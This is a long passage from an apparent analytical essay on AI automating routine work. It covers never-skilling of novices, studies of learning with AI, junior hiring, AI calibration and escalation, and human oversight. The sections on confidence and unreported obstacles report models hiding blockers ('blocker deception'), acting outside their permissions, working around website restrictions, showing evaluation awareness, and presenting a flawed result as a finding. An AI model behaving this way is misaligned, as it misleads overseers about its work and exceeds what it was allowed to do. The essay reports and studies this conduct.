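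Waymo's other disclosures have been selective. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative, speaking at a regulator's conference on 9 January, acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Three weeks later the company released the figure of 1,593 stops, but not how long each lasted. At a city hearing in March it declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published the two numbers needed for a rough estimate. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

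The city's records are incomplete as well. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. The city had documented at least four and thought the real number was higher, because its staff had been too busy to record every case.

Mistakes by remote staff are especially hard to count. The senator had asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none. In a reply dated five weeks after the agent's wrong answer in Austin, Waymo treated such information as confidential. Two weeks after that reply, the public learned what the agent had said from the NTSB, which was already investigating Waymo cars that passed school buses.

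A company's log of escalations, even if published in full, would leave out the exceptions that its software never flagged. The Swedish researchers could estimate how many cancers screening had missed because they followed the women for two years and counted the cancers that appeared. Anthropic's usage data doesn't include a similar count of the faulty code that developers accepted, and a bank can't tell from its call records how many customers accepted a wrong answer from the bot and hung up satisfied.

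## How new experts would learn if AI does the routine work

The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial had learned to read scans before AI took over any of the reading. Someone who becomes a claims handler in 2030 may never settle an ordinary claim, because the software will already have paid it. They may therefore never acquire the skill they would have learned from that work. This is called never-skilling, as distinct from deskilling, the loss of a skill already learned.

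Routine cases are good teaching material. A trainee who settles a few hundred vet bills learns what a normal bill looks like and can then recognise an odd one. Mistakes usually do little harm, and a supervisor can correct them the same day. Bainbridge's remark about later generations of operators was an early warning of never-skilling. Mitchell and colleagues similarly worry that users of AI agents may never develop the basic skills they need to become experts in the work they hand over.

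Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling, because a novice has no earlier results to compare with. A company can overlook it for years. Suppose a company has 30 claims handlers who each stay for 30 years, so that one retires and one novice joins each year. If it stops hiring novices, after ten years it has 20 handlers, and their average experience has risen from about 15 years to about 20. If the AI has also reduced the number of difficult claims, the team may appear to perform better than before. But when the company next needs a handler with ten years' experience, it will take ten years to train one, unless the company can hire someone a competitor has trained.

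### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects learning on the job. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

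The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask why code is wrong. An exception handler mostly does that kind of work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. This fits Bainbridge's point about learning through use.

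The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked it to write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts, and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
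| Asked questions on the first task, then handed over the second | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who used the AI to understand the library scored about as well as people who had no AI. But the programmers chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the curious ones might have learned more with any tool, and two people are too few to show that the first approach is best. Everyone took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later.

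Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as possible, which gave them a reason to hand the work to AI. Many employers create the same pressure. In the first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in the second, after explicit warnings. An employer who asks trainees to practise without AI should probably expect some of them to cheat.

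*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people solving logic puzzles improved less where AI replaced their own reasoning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of relying on AI improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite competitions, possibly because they had to qualify without AI, which selects people who still practise. If so, employers could use similar tests to find novices who have actually learned something, although testing alone won't produce more of them.

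### School mathematics with two kinds of tutor

The design of the AI seems to matter as much as the user's habits. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some had an AI tutor meant to give hints without giving away the answer.

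The trial's working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the estimates behind these scores:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

Students with the chatbot did much better in practice but then scored about 17% worse than the control group on the exam. The tutor's hints removed nearly all of that deficit. Students with the tutor still did no better on the exam than students with a textbook, even though their practice scores were more than twice as high. A manager who saw only the assisted work would have badly overestimated what the students had learned.

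GPT-4, the model behind both tools, gave the chatbot's users a correct answer only about half the time. Current models are far better at school mathematics, but that may not help students learn. Bastani and colleagues found that copying answers did more harm than the model's mistakes, and students would have even less reason to work through problems themselves if the chatbot were always right.

The better tutor needed a lot of preparation. Teachers supplied a correct solution to each practice problem, along with common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. An insurer could do this for routine claims, because it knows how they should turn out. It couldn't do this for new kinds of exceptions, but novices have to master the routine cases first.

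### A large fall in grades that is hard to explain

A more recent trial seems to show greater harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some classes at the University of Maryland an AI tutor that drew on course materials. The autumn 2025 trial included 2,379 students and 30 instructors. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all the courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, but this estimate was less certain.

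However, only about 15% of the students who had access ever used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, adds that about 40% of these users had a single session, and that only two instructors ended the term with the tutor in a mode that guides students towards an answer. If using the tutor caused the whole effect, the grades of the 15% who used it would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take a student from the middle of the class almost to the bottom.

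Access could have affected non-users in another way, for example if instructors with the tutor changed how they taught. It seems at least as likely that the two groups of instructors differed by chance, since only 30 were randomly assigned and they may grade differently. The university's provost told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that the study had no clear findings. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors harm learning, despite the random assignment and the large effect.

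### Support agents during an outage

The best evidence that people can learn from AI at work comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read customer chats and suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore. Agents with AI resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

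The software occasionally failed and made no suggestions, which let researchers test what the agents had learned. During these outages, agents who had worked with the AI for some time still handled chats faster than before they had it, which suggests the AI had not simply been doing the thinking for them. The gain was larger among agents who had followed its suggestions more closely, which suggests that copying doesn't always prevent learning.

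This evidence also has weaknesses. Agents who followed the suggestions closely may already have been more eager to learn. The main measure during outages was chat length, and a short chat can still give the customer a wrong answer. But the study followed real workers for months, while the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study worked for about an hour, so its results should count at least as much.

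The agents may have learned more because of how they worked with the AI. The assistant was trained on the company's past chats, including those of its best agents, so novices saw good replies many times a day. They still had to choose a reply, and the customer's reaction soon gave them some idea whether it had worked. A programmer who pastes in a finished solution gets little feedback beyond seeing that it runs.

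The support agents also still handled every chat. If the company had let the AI answer the routine ones alone, a novice would have seen neither the customer's question nor the good reply. The outage result is therefore encouraging about AI as an adviser, but it doesn't show that people can learn to handle exceptions once AI handles the routine cases.

### Courses designed by their teachers

Until recently, researchers rarely had both a large sample and a measure of learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found that records of AI use covered millions of interactions but did not measure learning, and that the experiments that measured it had at most about 1,000 participants.

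Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes. They let instructors design their own AI tools and randomly assigned classes to start using them immediately or a term later. The instructors built practice tutors, simulations, role-play exercises and coaches that asked questions. Two researchers from the Turkish trial, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, also worked on this one.

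The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations on exams that students took without AI, mostly on paper under supervision. Given the margin of error, the true benefit could be as small as 0.06 or as large as 0.59. The instructors had presumably volunteered because they were interested in AI, and less willing teachers might not do as well. Students in the other classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots, so the result doesn't show how the tools compare with no AI at all. That makes it more useful to an employer, whose trainees will also have chatbots at home.

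Guidance on how to use AI may help students by itself. In a university experiment by the economist Sebastian Gallegos, such guidance raised final-exam scores by 0.21 standard deviations. *One Click Away*, a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, found smaller gains of 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year from an online maths programme with an AI tutor. The programme produced similar gains without the tutor.

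Research on calculators also gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' problem-solving. But students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, and an AI system can do that for them.

These trials suggest that AI harms learning when it lets novices skip the thinking, and can help when they still have to do it. That conclusion doesn't depend on the Maryland result, but most of the evidence comes from classrooms. Schools have a reason to choose a tool that gives hints because their purpose is to teach, while an employer who wants the claim settled by noon would usually prefer a tool that gives the answer.

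### What workers report about their own thinking

Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of generative AI use from 319 knowledge workers. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking on the task. Lee and colleagues cite Bainbridge and suggest that knowledge workers may lose practice in judgement in the same way as plant operators.

The survey can't show that this has happened. It measured how much thinking people said they did on particular tasks, and someone may sensibly think less about a task that the AI does well. The same people also reported their confidence, so a tendency to answer cautiously could create a link between confidence and thinking.

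People are also poor judges of their own learning. The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot learned less but didn't think so, and those who used the hint-giving tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. A survey of students could therefore miss a loss in learning or show a gain that didn't happen.

### Fewer first jobs

Novices can't learn from either kind of AI at work if nobody hires them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed records up to July 2025 from ADP, a large American payroll company. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in those occupations most exposed to AI held steady or grew.

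Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) used résumés and job advertisements instead of payrolls, covering about 62 million workers. They found that at firms that had advertised for people to bring in generative AI, junior employment fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The decline came mostly from hiring fewer juniors, not from dismissing more of them. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, reports that by June 2026 several other studies had also found weaker employment among juniors in occupations exposed to AI.

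AI isn't the only possible cause. US interest rates rose from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023, which made it more expensive for firms to expand. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and their demand for programmers was already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to rule out such causes by comparing workers within the same firm at the same time. This removes the effect of any shock that affects all of a firm's staff equally. But a firm that is short of money may stop hiring juniors first, since they take time to become useful, and may cut most in the departments it had expanded too quickly. If those are also the departments most exposed to AI, interest rates could still explain part of the fall. The gap within firms makes AI a more likely cause, but it doesn't show how much of the fall is due to AI.

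Even if AI caused the entire drop in junior hiring, that drop doesn't have to lead to a shortage of experts later. If AI halves the number of exceptions, companies may need only half as many people to handle them. A shortage could occur if companies cut hiring in proportion to routine work, which can disappear within a few years, while the need for experts falls more slowly or returns when conditions change.

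### Who pays for an apprentice

Economists have explained why a company that expects to need experts may not train them, even when both the company and the trainee could gain.

Suppose training a novice takes up €40,000 worth of an expert's time each year. The novice does routine work worth €60,000, so the firm can pay a wage of €20,000 and break even. In effect, the novice pays for the training by accepting a wage €40,000 below the value of the work. If an AI system can then do the same work for €5,000, the novice saves the firm only that much, and the firm breaks even only if the novice pays it €35,000 a year.

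The training may still be worth far more than that to the novice, say €500,000 in extra earnings over a career. But most novices don't have the money, and in Ide's model they can't easily borrow it because much of an expert's knowledge is tacit, meaning the expert can't fully put it into words. A contract therefore can't specify exactly what the expert must teach, a court can't check whether the novice has learned it, and a lender can't repossess it. Wages can't fall below zero, so cheap labour is the only payment a novice can offer, and AI has made that labour less valuable.

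A firm could pay to train a novice and hope to profit from their expertise later. But once trained, the novice can leave for a competitor that can offer a higher wage because it spent nothing on training. So although every firm wants plenty of experts, each would prefer that someone else train them.

*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) models one expert training one apprentice. The apprentice can leave once fully trained, so the expert teaches slowly to keep getting cheap labour. Garicano and Rayo have since applied this approach to AI. AI threatens such apprenticeships by doing the apprentice's work, but it could also help sustain them if it makes a fully trained expert more valuable.

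Ide models the whole economy and finds that automation can slow growth even if no entry-level jobs disappear. In the model, each novice works for one expert and ends up as skilled as that expert. Suppose the best expert in a field used to need four novices, and automation reduces this to two. The other two find work with a less skilled expert, who couldn't previously afford to hire anyone. Output rises at first, because machines do more of the routine work and more experts are producing. But the next generation contains two people trained by the best expert instead of four, so fewer people can pass on that expert's skill, and growth slows.

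Automation can also have the opposite effect. If it saves the best expert enough supervision time to run three projects instead of one, each with two novices, that expert trains six people instead of two. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first case better, but no study has yet tracked whom displaced juniors learn from, and employment figures don't include that information.

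The model's main simplification is its assumption that novices learn only from the expert they work for. But the support agents seem to have learned partly from an AI system that passed on the habits of people they had never met. If AI can do this in other jobs, the best expert could in effect train thousands of novices, and the shortage of good mentors would matter much less. Advice on common customer problems is probably easier to pass on this way than the judgement behind difficult decisions that an expert may make only a few times a year.

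### Practising on old cases

If AI handles the real routine cases, trainees could practice on simulated ones. This would be easier in an office than in a power plant. The simulator at Three Mile Island couldn't reproduce what the operators would see, whereas an old insurance claim looks the same on a screen as it did when it arrived. A trainee could decide the claim, then find out what an experienced handler did and how it turned out.

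Practice on routine cases might not cost much. If a trainee needs 2,000 ordinary claims to learn what normal looks like, and each takes ten minutes, the practice would take about 333 hours, or a little over eight working weeks. The number of claims and the time per claim are both guesses, and a profession whose cases last for months would need far longer. The practice also produces nothing the employer can sell, so there is still the question of who pays for it. But many firms could afford it for short cases, especially with an AI tutor to give feedback.

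AI could also play the customer. In the trial by Li and colleagues, eight classes used role-play in which students questioned simulated people or organisations, and eight used interactive simulations. Most classes combined several tools, and the trial was too small to show which had helped. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate school, so AI can evidently teach some things well. But exam questions have known answers and include all the information needed to reach them.

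Real cases often lack that information, and part of a handler's skill is knowing what is missing and whom to call. An archive holds only answers to questions someone thought to ask. A simulated customer can answer new questions, but its designers have to decide what it is hiding, so trainees may learn to detect only the kinds of fraud the designers already know about.

Another weakness of old files is that they record what the company believed, which may be wrong. If a handler wrongly paid a claim in 2024 and nobody noticed, the file will list the payment as correct, and a trainee who studies it will learn to pay similar claims. Some of these unnoticed mistakes are the cases trainees most need to study, but the company can't identify them.

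Simulated practice can probably replace much of a novice's early work on ordinary cases, but it is much less likely to replace the later years of dealing with real customers and the consequences of one's own decisions. None of these trials compared how people trained only on simulated cases and people trained on real ones handled unfamiliar exceptions. An insurer could run that experiment with its next group of trainees if it still has enough ordinary claims to train half of them.

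## Whether AI can solve novel problems and report what it cannot handle

Training novices to handle exceptions is worthwhile only if there will still be cases that people can handle better than AI. The proposal for human exception handlers assumes that these will be the novel cases, and that the AI will recognise them and pass them on. After the AI results of 2026, novelty no longer looks like a reliable sign that a person will do better. The evidence on whether AI reports its own limits is mixed.

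### Open problems

Unsolved mathematical problems are strongly novel because an AI has no worked answer to copy. The most famous was arguably the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models, as djbinder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four.

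AI has also solved famous problems in complexity theory, which studies how much computation a task requires. In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving some notoriously difficult problems exactly. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

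That proof was part of a much larger release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, solving 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000.

Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a fast computer might find by trying many candidates. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

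Even if AI only recombines what people have already invented, as some also suspect, that doesn't distinguish it very well from people. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the AI's solutions to two very different problems. He still called the solutions "deeply creative", and noted that mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks, which they use repeatedly. A claims handler facing a new kind of fraud would probably also combine familiar ideas.

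In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues listed the ability to handle novelty among humans' decisive advantages over AI. They relied partly on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles. People succeeded in 62% of attempts, while the leading AI systems of early 2025 scored under 5%. A later test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it in September, up from 7.8% for its predecessor. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, said that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. An employer who reserved such problems for people in August would have had to reconsider that division of work within weeks.

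OpenAI's model made no progress on more than 3,600 of the problems it tried, so AI often fails on novel problems. But people had failed to solve those problems too, so the model's failure doesn't show that a person would do better.

### Work that fell short of staff standards

The AI research group Epoch AI got a very different result when it tested models on its own work. As Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, in the October round Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, and had its own workspace and Google account. It attempted each task once, without human help.

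Epoch's staff graded the results against the standard they expect of employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely automate the task. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. The models may have met the easier requirements, and a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

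Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in about a month.

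This test is small, comes from one employer, and sets a demanding standard. A new employee with one attempt and no feedback might also fail several of the tasks. But the failures are informative because most of this work is far less novel than resolving the Riemann hypothesis. In October, for instance, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer made a clean one.

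| Task | Is it novel? | Is the goal clear? | Is there a quick check? | Best AI result in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous open problem | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the proof is in a form a computer can check | Many solved |
| ARC-AGI-3 environment | Yes | No, the player has to discover it | Yes, the environment responds to each move | About human level |
| Basic chart for Epoch | No | Yes | Yes, someone looks at it | Acceptable, usually at the first attempt |
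| Graphic in Epoch's style | No | Only from examples | Partly, a designer can judge it | Below staff standard |
| Planning an informative experiment | Partly | No | No | Below staff standard |

In this small selection, whether an answer can be checked quickly predicts success better than whether the problem is familiar. One likely reason is that developers can cheaply train a model on millions of attempts if a program can grade them. This is harder for "an informative experiment", because people would have to judge each attempt and might disagree.

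Creating clear goals and quick checks also takes human work. Epoch AI maintains a separate set of unsolved mathematical problems for which a program can check any proposed solution. The set's main cost is paying mathematicians to formulate the problems and build the checkers. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom prepared a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Some were ambiguous, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before anyone could say whether it had been solved.

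Missing context is another obstacle that has little to do with novelty. In mathematics, the problem statement usually contains everything a solver needs, and Anderson (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* that a link to it should be enough for the AI. The pet insurance claim for a dog the customer has already sold is ordinary except that one fact is missing. A more intelligent system couldn't deduce the sale from a matching date and policy number. A person could discover it by phoning the customer, but so could an AI system with permission to phone. Some cases will therefore be left to people because of what the company lets its software see and do.

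AI agents also succeed less often as tasks get longer, according to an analysis by Toby Ord that Margondai and colleagues cite. In its simplest version, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. If it completes half of all tasks that take a person eight hours, it will complete 99% of tasks that take a person about seven minutes. An agent that catches its own mistakes would do better, but a long routine job could still need a person more than a short, novel one does.

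If the cases left to people are ambiguous, poorly documented or hard to check, the best exception handler may be someone who knows the customers and the purpose of the work, rather than someone good at solving unfamiliar puzzles. These cases also change as AI improves. Epoch removed the basic chart from its test because AI had become good enough at it, and now partly automates that step.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

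Even if people handle some cases better than AI, those cases have to reach them. An AI system that decides when to escalate a case to a person needs to estimate how likely it is to be right. Its estimates are calibrated if they match its actual accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Declining to answer is called abstention, and an office can escalate the cases on which the system abstains.

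Calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose three programs each process 1,000 claims and would get 900 right. Each escalates any claim for which its stated confidence is below 90%.

| Program | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Claims escalated | Errors nobody sees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% on every claim | 90% | 0 | 100 |
| B | 99% on 800 claims, 54% on 200 | 99% and 54% | 200 | 8 |
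| C | 99% on 800 claims, 95% on 200 | 99% and 54% | 0 | 100 |

Program A is perfectly calibrated but useless for escalation, because its confidence scores don't separate its good answers from its bad ones. Program B is also calibrated, and it escalates 92 of its 100 errors to people. Program C is overconfident, but it gives its worse answers lower confidence. Once the company had checked enough past claims to discover the problem, it could fix it by raising the threshold to 97%. That fix may stop working for new kinds of claims, where the company needs it most.

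Early language models often lacked even Program C's ability to rank its answers. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues in which models mostly stated confidence of 80% to 100%, whether or not they were right. In 2025, leading models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions. A model that was 90% confident in every answer and got 15% of them right would have an error of 75 percentage points. Both results are from models much weaker than current ones, and Humanity's Last Exam was bound to make overconfidence look severe because it was full of questions the models couldn't answer.

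Some overconfidence may persist, though. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that a language model with calibrated probabilities must sometimes invent rare facts. A model can avoid this by declining to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual training and tests reward guessing.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, so it should never abstain. If a wrong answer costs three points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above 75%, since

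$$
0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0.
$$

This is another form of Chow's reject rule. It suggests that developers could get models to abstain more often by changing how they score answers, although a model that often declines to answer may look worse to customers than one that guesses.

Margondai and colleagues seem too generous to people when they write that human experts typically know the limits of their competence in a way that current models do not. Airline pilots overrated their manual flying, and students misjudged what they had learned. An escalation system can work even if the AI judges its own limits no better than a person would, as long as its confidence is informative enough to find most of the errors.

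Evidence from 2026 suggests that current models also misjudge finished work. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In the November round, models preferred their own output to better work by people. A system that mistakes flawed work for good work has no reason to escalate it, however carefully its owner sets the threshold.

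### Obstacles that go unreported

Sometimes a system runs into a plain obstacle, such as a missing file, and doesn't need to estimate anything. The useful response is to report the obstacle and perhaps stop.

OpenAI has tested what its models do when a task is difficult or impossible. In September it reported that, without the safeguards it uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol acted on targets outside its permissions in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But a model that stays within its permissions can still hand in incomplete work without saying so.

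In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". An omission can mislead a reader whatever its cause. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions.

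For an exception handler, an unreported obstacle can be worse than a wrong guess. Suppose an AI system can't open the vet's report attached to a claim and recommends payment based on the invoice alone, without mentioning the problem. A handler who reads only the summary will think the system considered both documents. Many experienced users of coding agents supervise in roughly this way.

Some obstacles can be detected without relying on the AI's honesty. For example, ordinary software can log that a file failed to open and automatically escalate the claim. Such a check is much harder to build for an obstacle like an ambiguous instruction, because the AI may pick one interpretation without mentioning that there were others.

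Good test results may also overstate how often a model reports obstacles at work, because the system card found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases they had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### A stronger AI for the hard cases

If AI can solve novel problems but a cheap model can't always tell when a problem is too hard for it, a company could send the difficult cases to a better model. People would then stop handling exceptions but remain responsible for goals, values and the final result. Users already divide work between cheaper and better models. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra for "your hardest projects" and the cheaper Sol for "everyday work". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult,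 complex or long tasks, but finds it not noticeably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most others.

AI has several advantages over people in handling exceptions. A model doesn't lose its skill between difficult cases or get bored waiting for one. When requests surge, a company can run extra copies of the model for an hour instead of keeping spare staff, although every copy may fail on the same case.

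A stronger model could also look for exceptions that the first model didn't flag. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output, where a token is a short piece of text. If checking a claim takes 10,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output, it costs 20 cents, so an insurer could recheck 10,000 claims a day for $2,000. At five minutes a claim, the same job would take more than 100 people working eight-hour days. The stronger model might miss some of the same exceptions, particularly if the same company trained both, but checking every claim wouldn't depend on the first model's confidence.

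Some cases will still be left over. In the earlier example, an insurer's small team could stay in practice by handling 100 escalated claims a day. If a stronger AI settles 95 of those claims correctly, only five remain, the ones that neither AI could settle. Five claims a day may not keep even one person busy, so Bainbridge's "final irony" applies again.

The company might decide that nobody needs to handle those five claims. If they are small, it could pay them all and accept the cost of the mistakes. Accepting mistakes this way is sensible for pet insurance but unacceptable when running a reactor.

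### Judging work one could not do

Advocates of this arrangement can reply that setting goals doesn't require practice at the work. A patient can decide whether an operation is worth the risk without being able to perform it. In The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), the mathematician Sébastien Bubeck says AI models "don't have broader agendas". Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing, suggests in the same article that mathematicians may spend more time choosing research directions and judging which ideas matter.

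But these jobs often take expertise too. Bloom needed to understand the mathematics to decide what an ambiguous Erdős problem should mean. Technical choices can also involve value judgments that are easy to miss. If an AI proposes a rule that catches more fraud but delays payment to 200 honest customers a month, a manager should decide whether that is fair, but can do so only if the AI reports the trade-off or the manager knows enough to ask about it.

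Mathematics has an unusually good way to check results. Lean, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language, can confirm every step without anyone having to understand the argument. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, which Leech and colleagues identified as the remaining check for the October results with Lean certificates. This usually takes far less work than reading the proof. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of a major proof in theoretical physics while the 1,147-page written version was still unreleased.

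Even when AI solves a novel problem, people may be unable to use the correct result. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. This is part of his case for keeping human understanding central, although he notes that people could also leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

Office work has no equivalent of Lean, so a manager may have to rely on the AI's track record. This can work when the AI makes many similar decisions and their results become visible. But as in the Utah pilot, checking a sample helps only if the checker can recognise a mistake, and a wrongly paid claim can look exactly like a correct one. For a rare decision, such as how to respond to a new kind of fraud, there may be no track record.

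Anderson argues that people have to spend many hours working through examples and failed attempts even to appreciate mathematics properly. Judging an experiment probably takes similar practice. The Epoch researchers who graded Astra's pilot study could see that its "finding" came from a badly chosen setting, presumably because they had run such experiments themselves. A manager who had only asked an AI to run them would be more likely to publish the result.

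## Remedies and legal duties of human oversight

If judging a machine's work takes practice at doing that work, an obvious remedy is to have people keep doing some of it. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Aviation regulators now recommend something similar, but airlines have found it hard to arrange.

### Flying by hand

*Flightpath Management* (2022), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. It says pilots should sometimes fly the whole departure and arrival this way, and potentially the entire flight. The captain decides whether to do so after weighing the weather, traffic and other risks. The circular warns against quotas such as ten hours a month unless validated scientific evidence supports them, and it does not settle how much practice is enough.

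EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European regulator, is more cautious. It encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on commercial flights, but advises airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise. Neither document is binding. US rules do require some manual flying in the simulator, including practice with unreliable airspeed readings like those on Air France 447.

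In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to promote manual flying, but they followed this advice unevenly. For its report *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General visited nine randomly selected US airlines. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed how often their pilots used the autopilot. One airline restricted manual flying to "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them.

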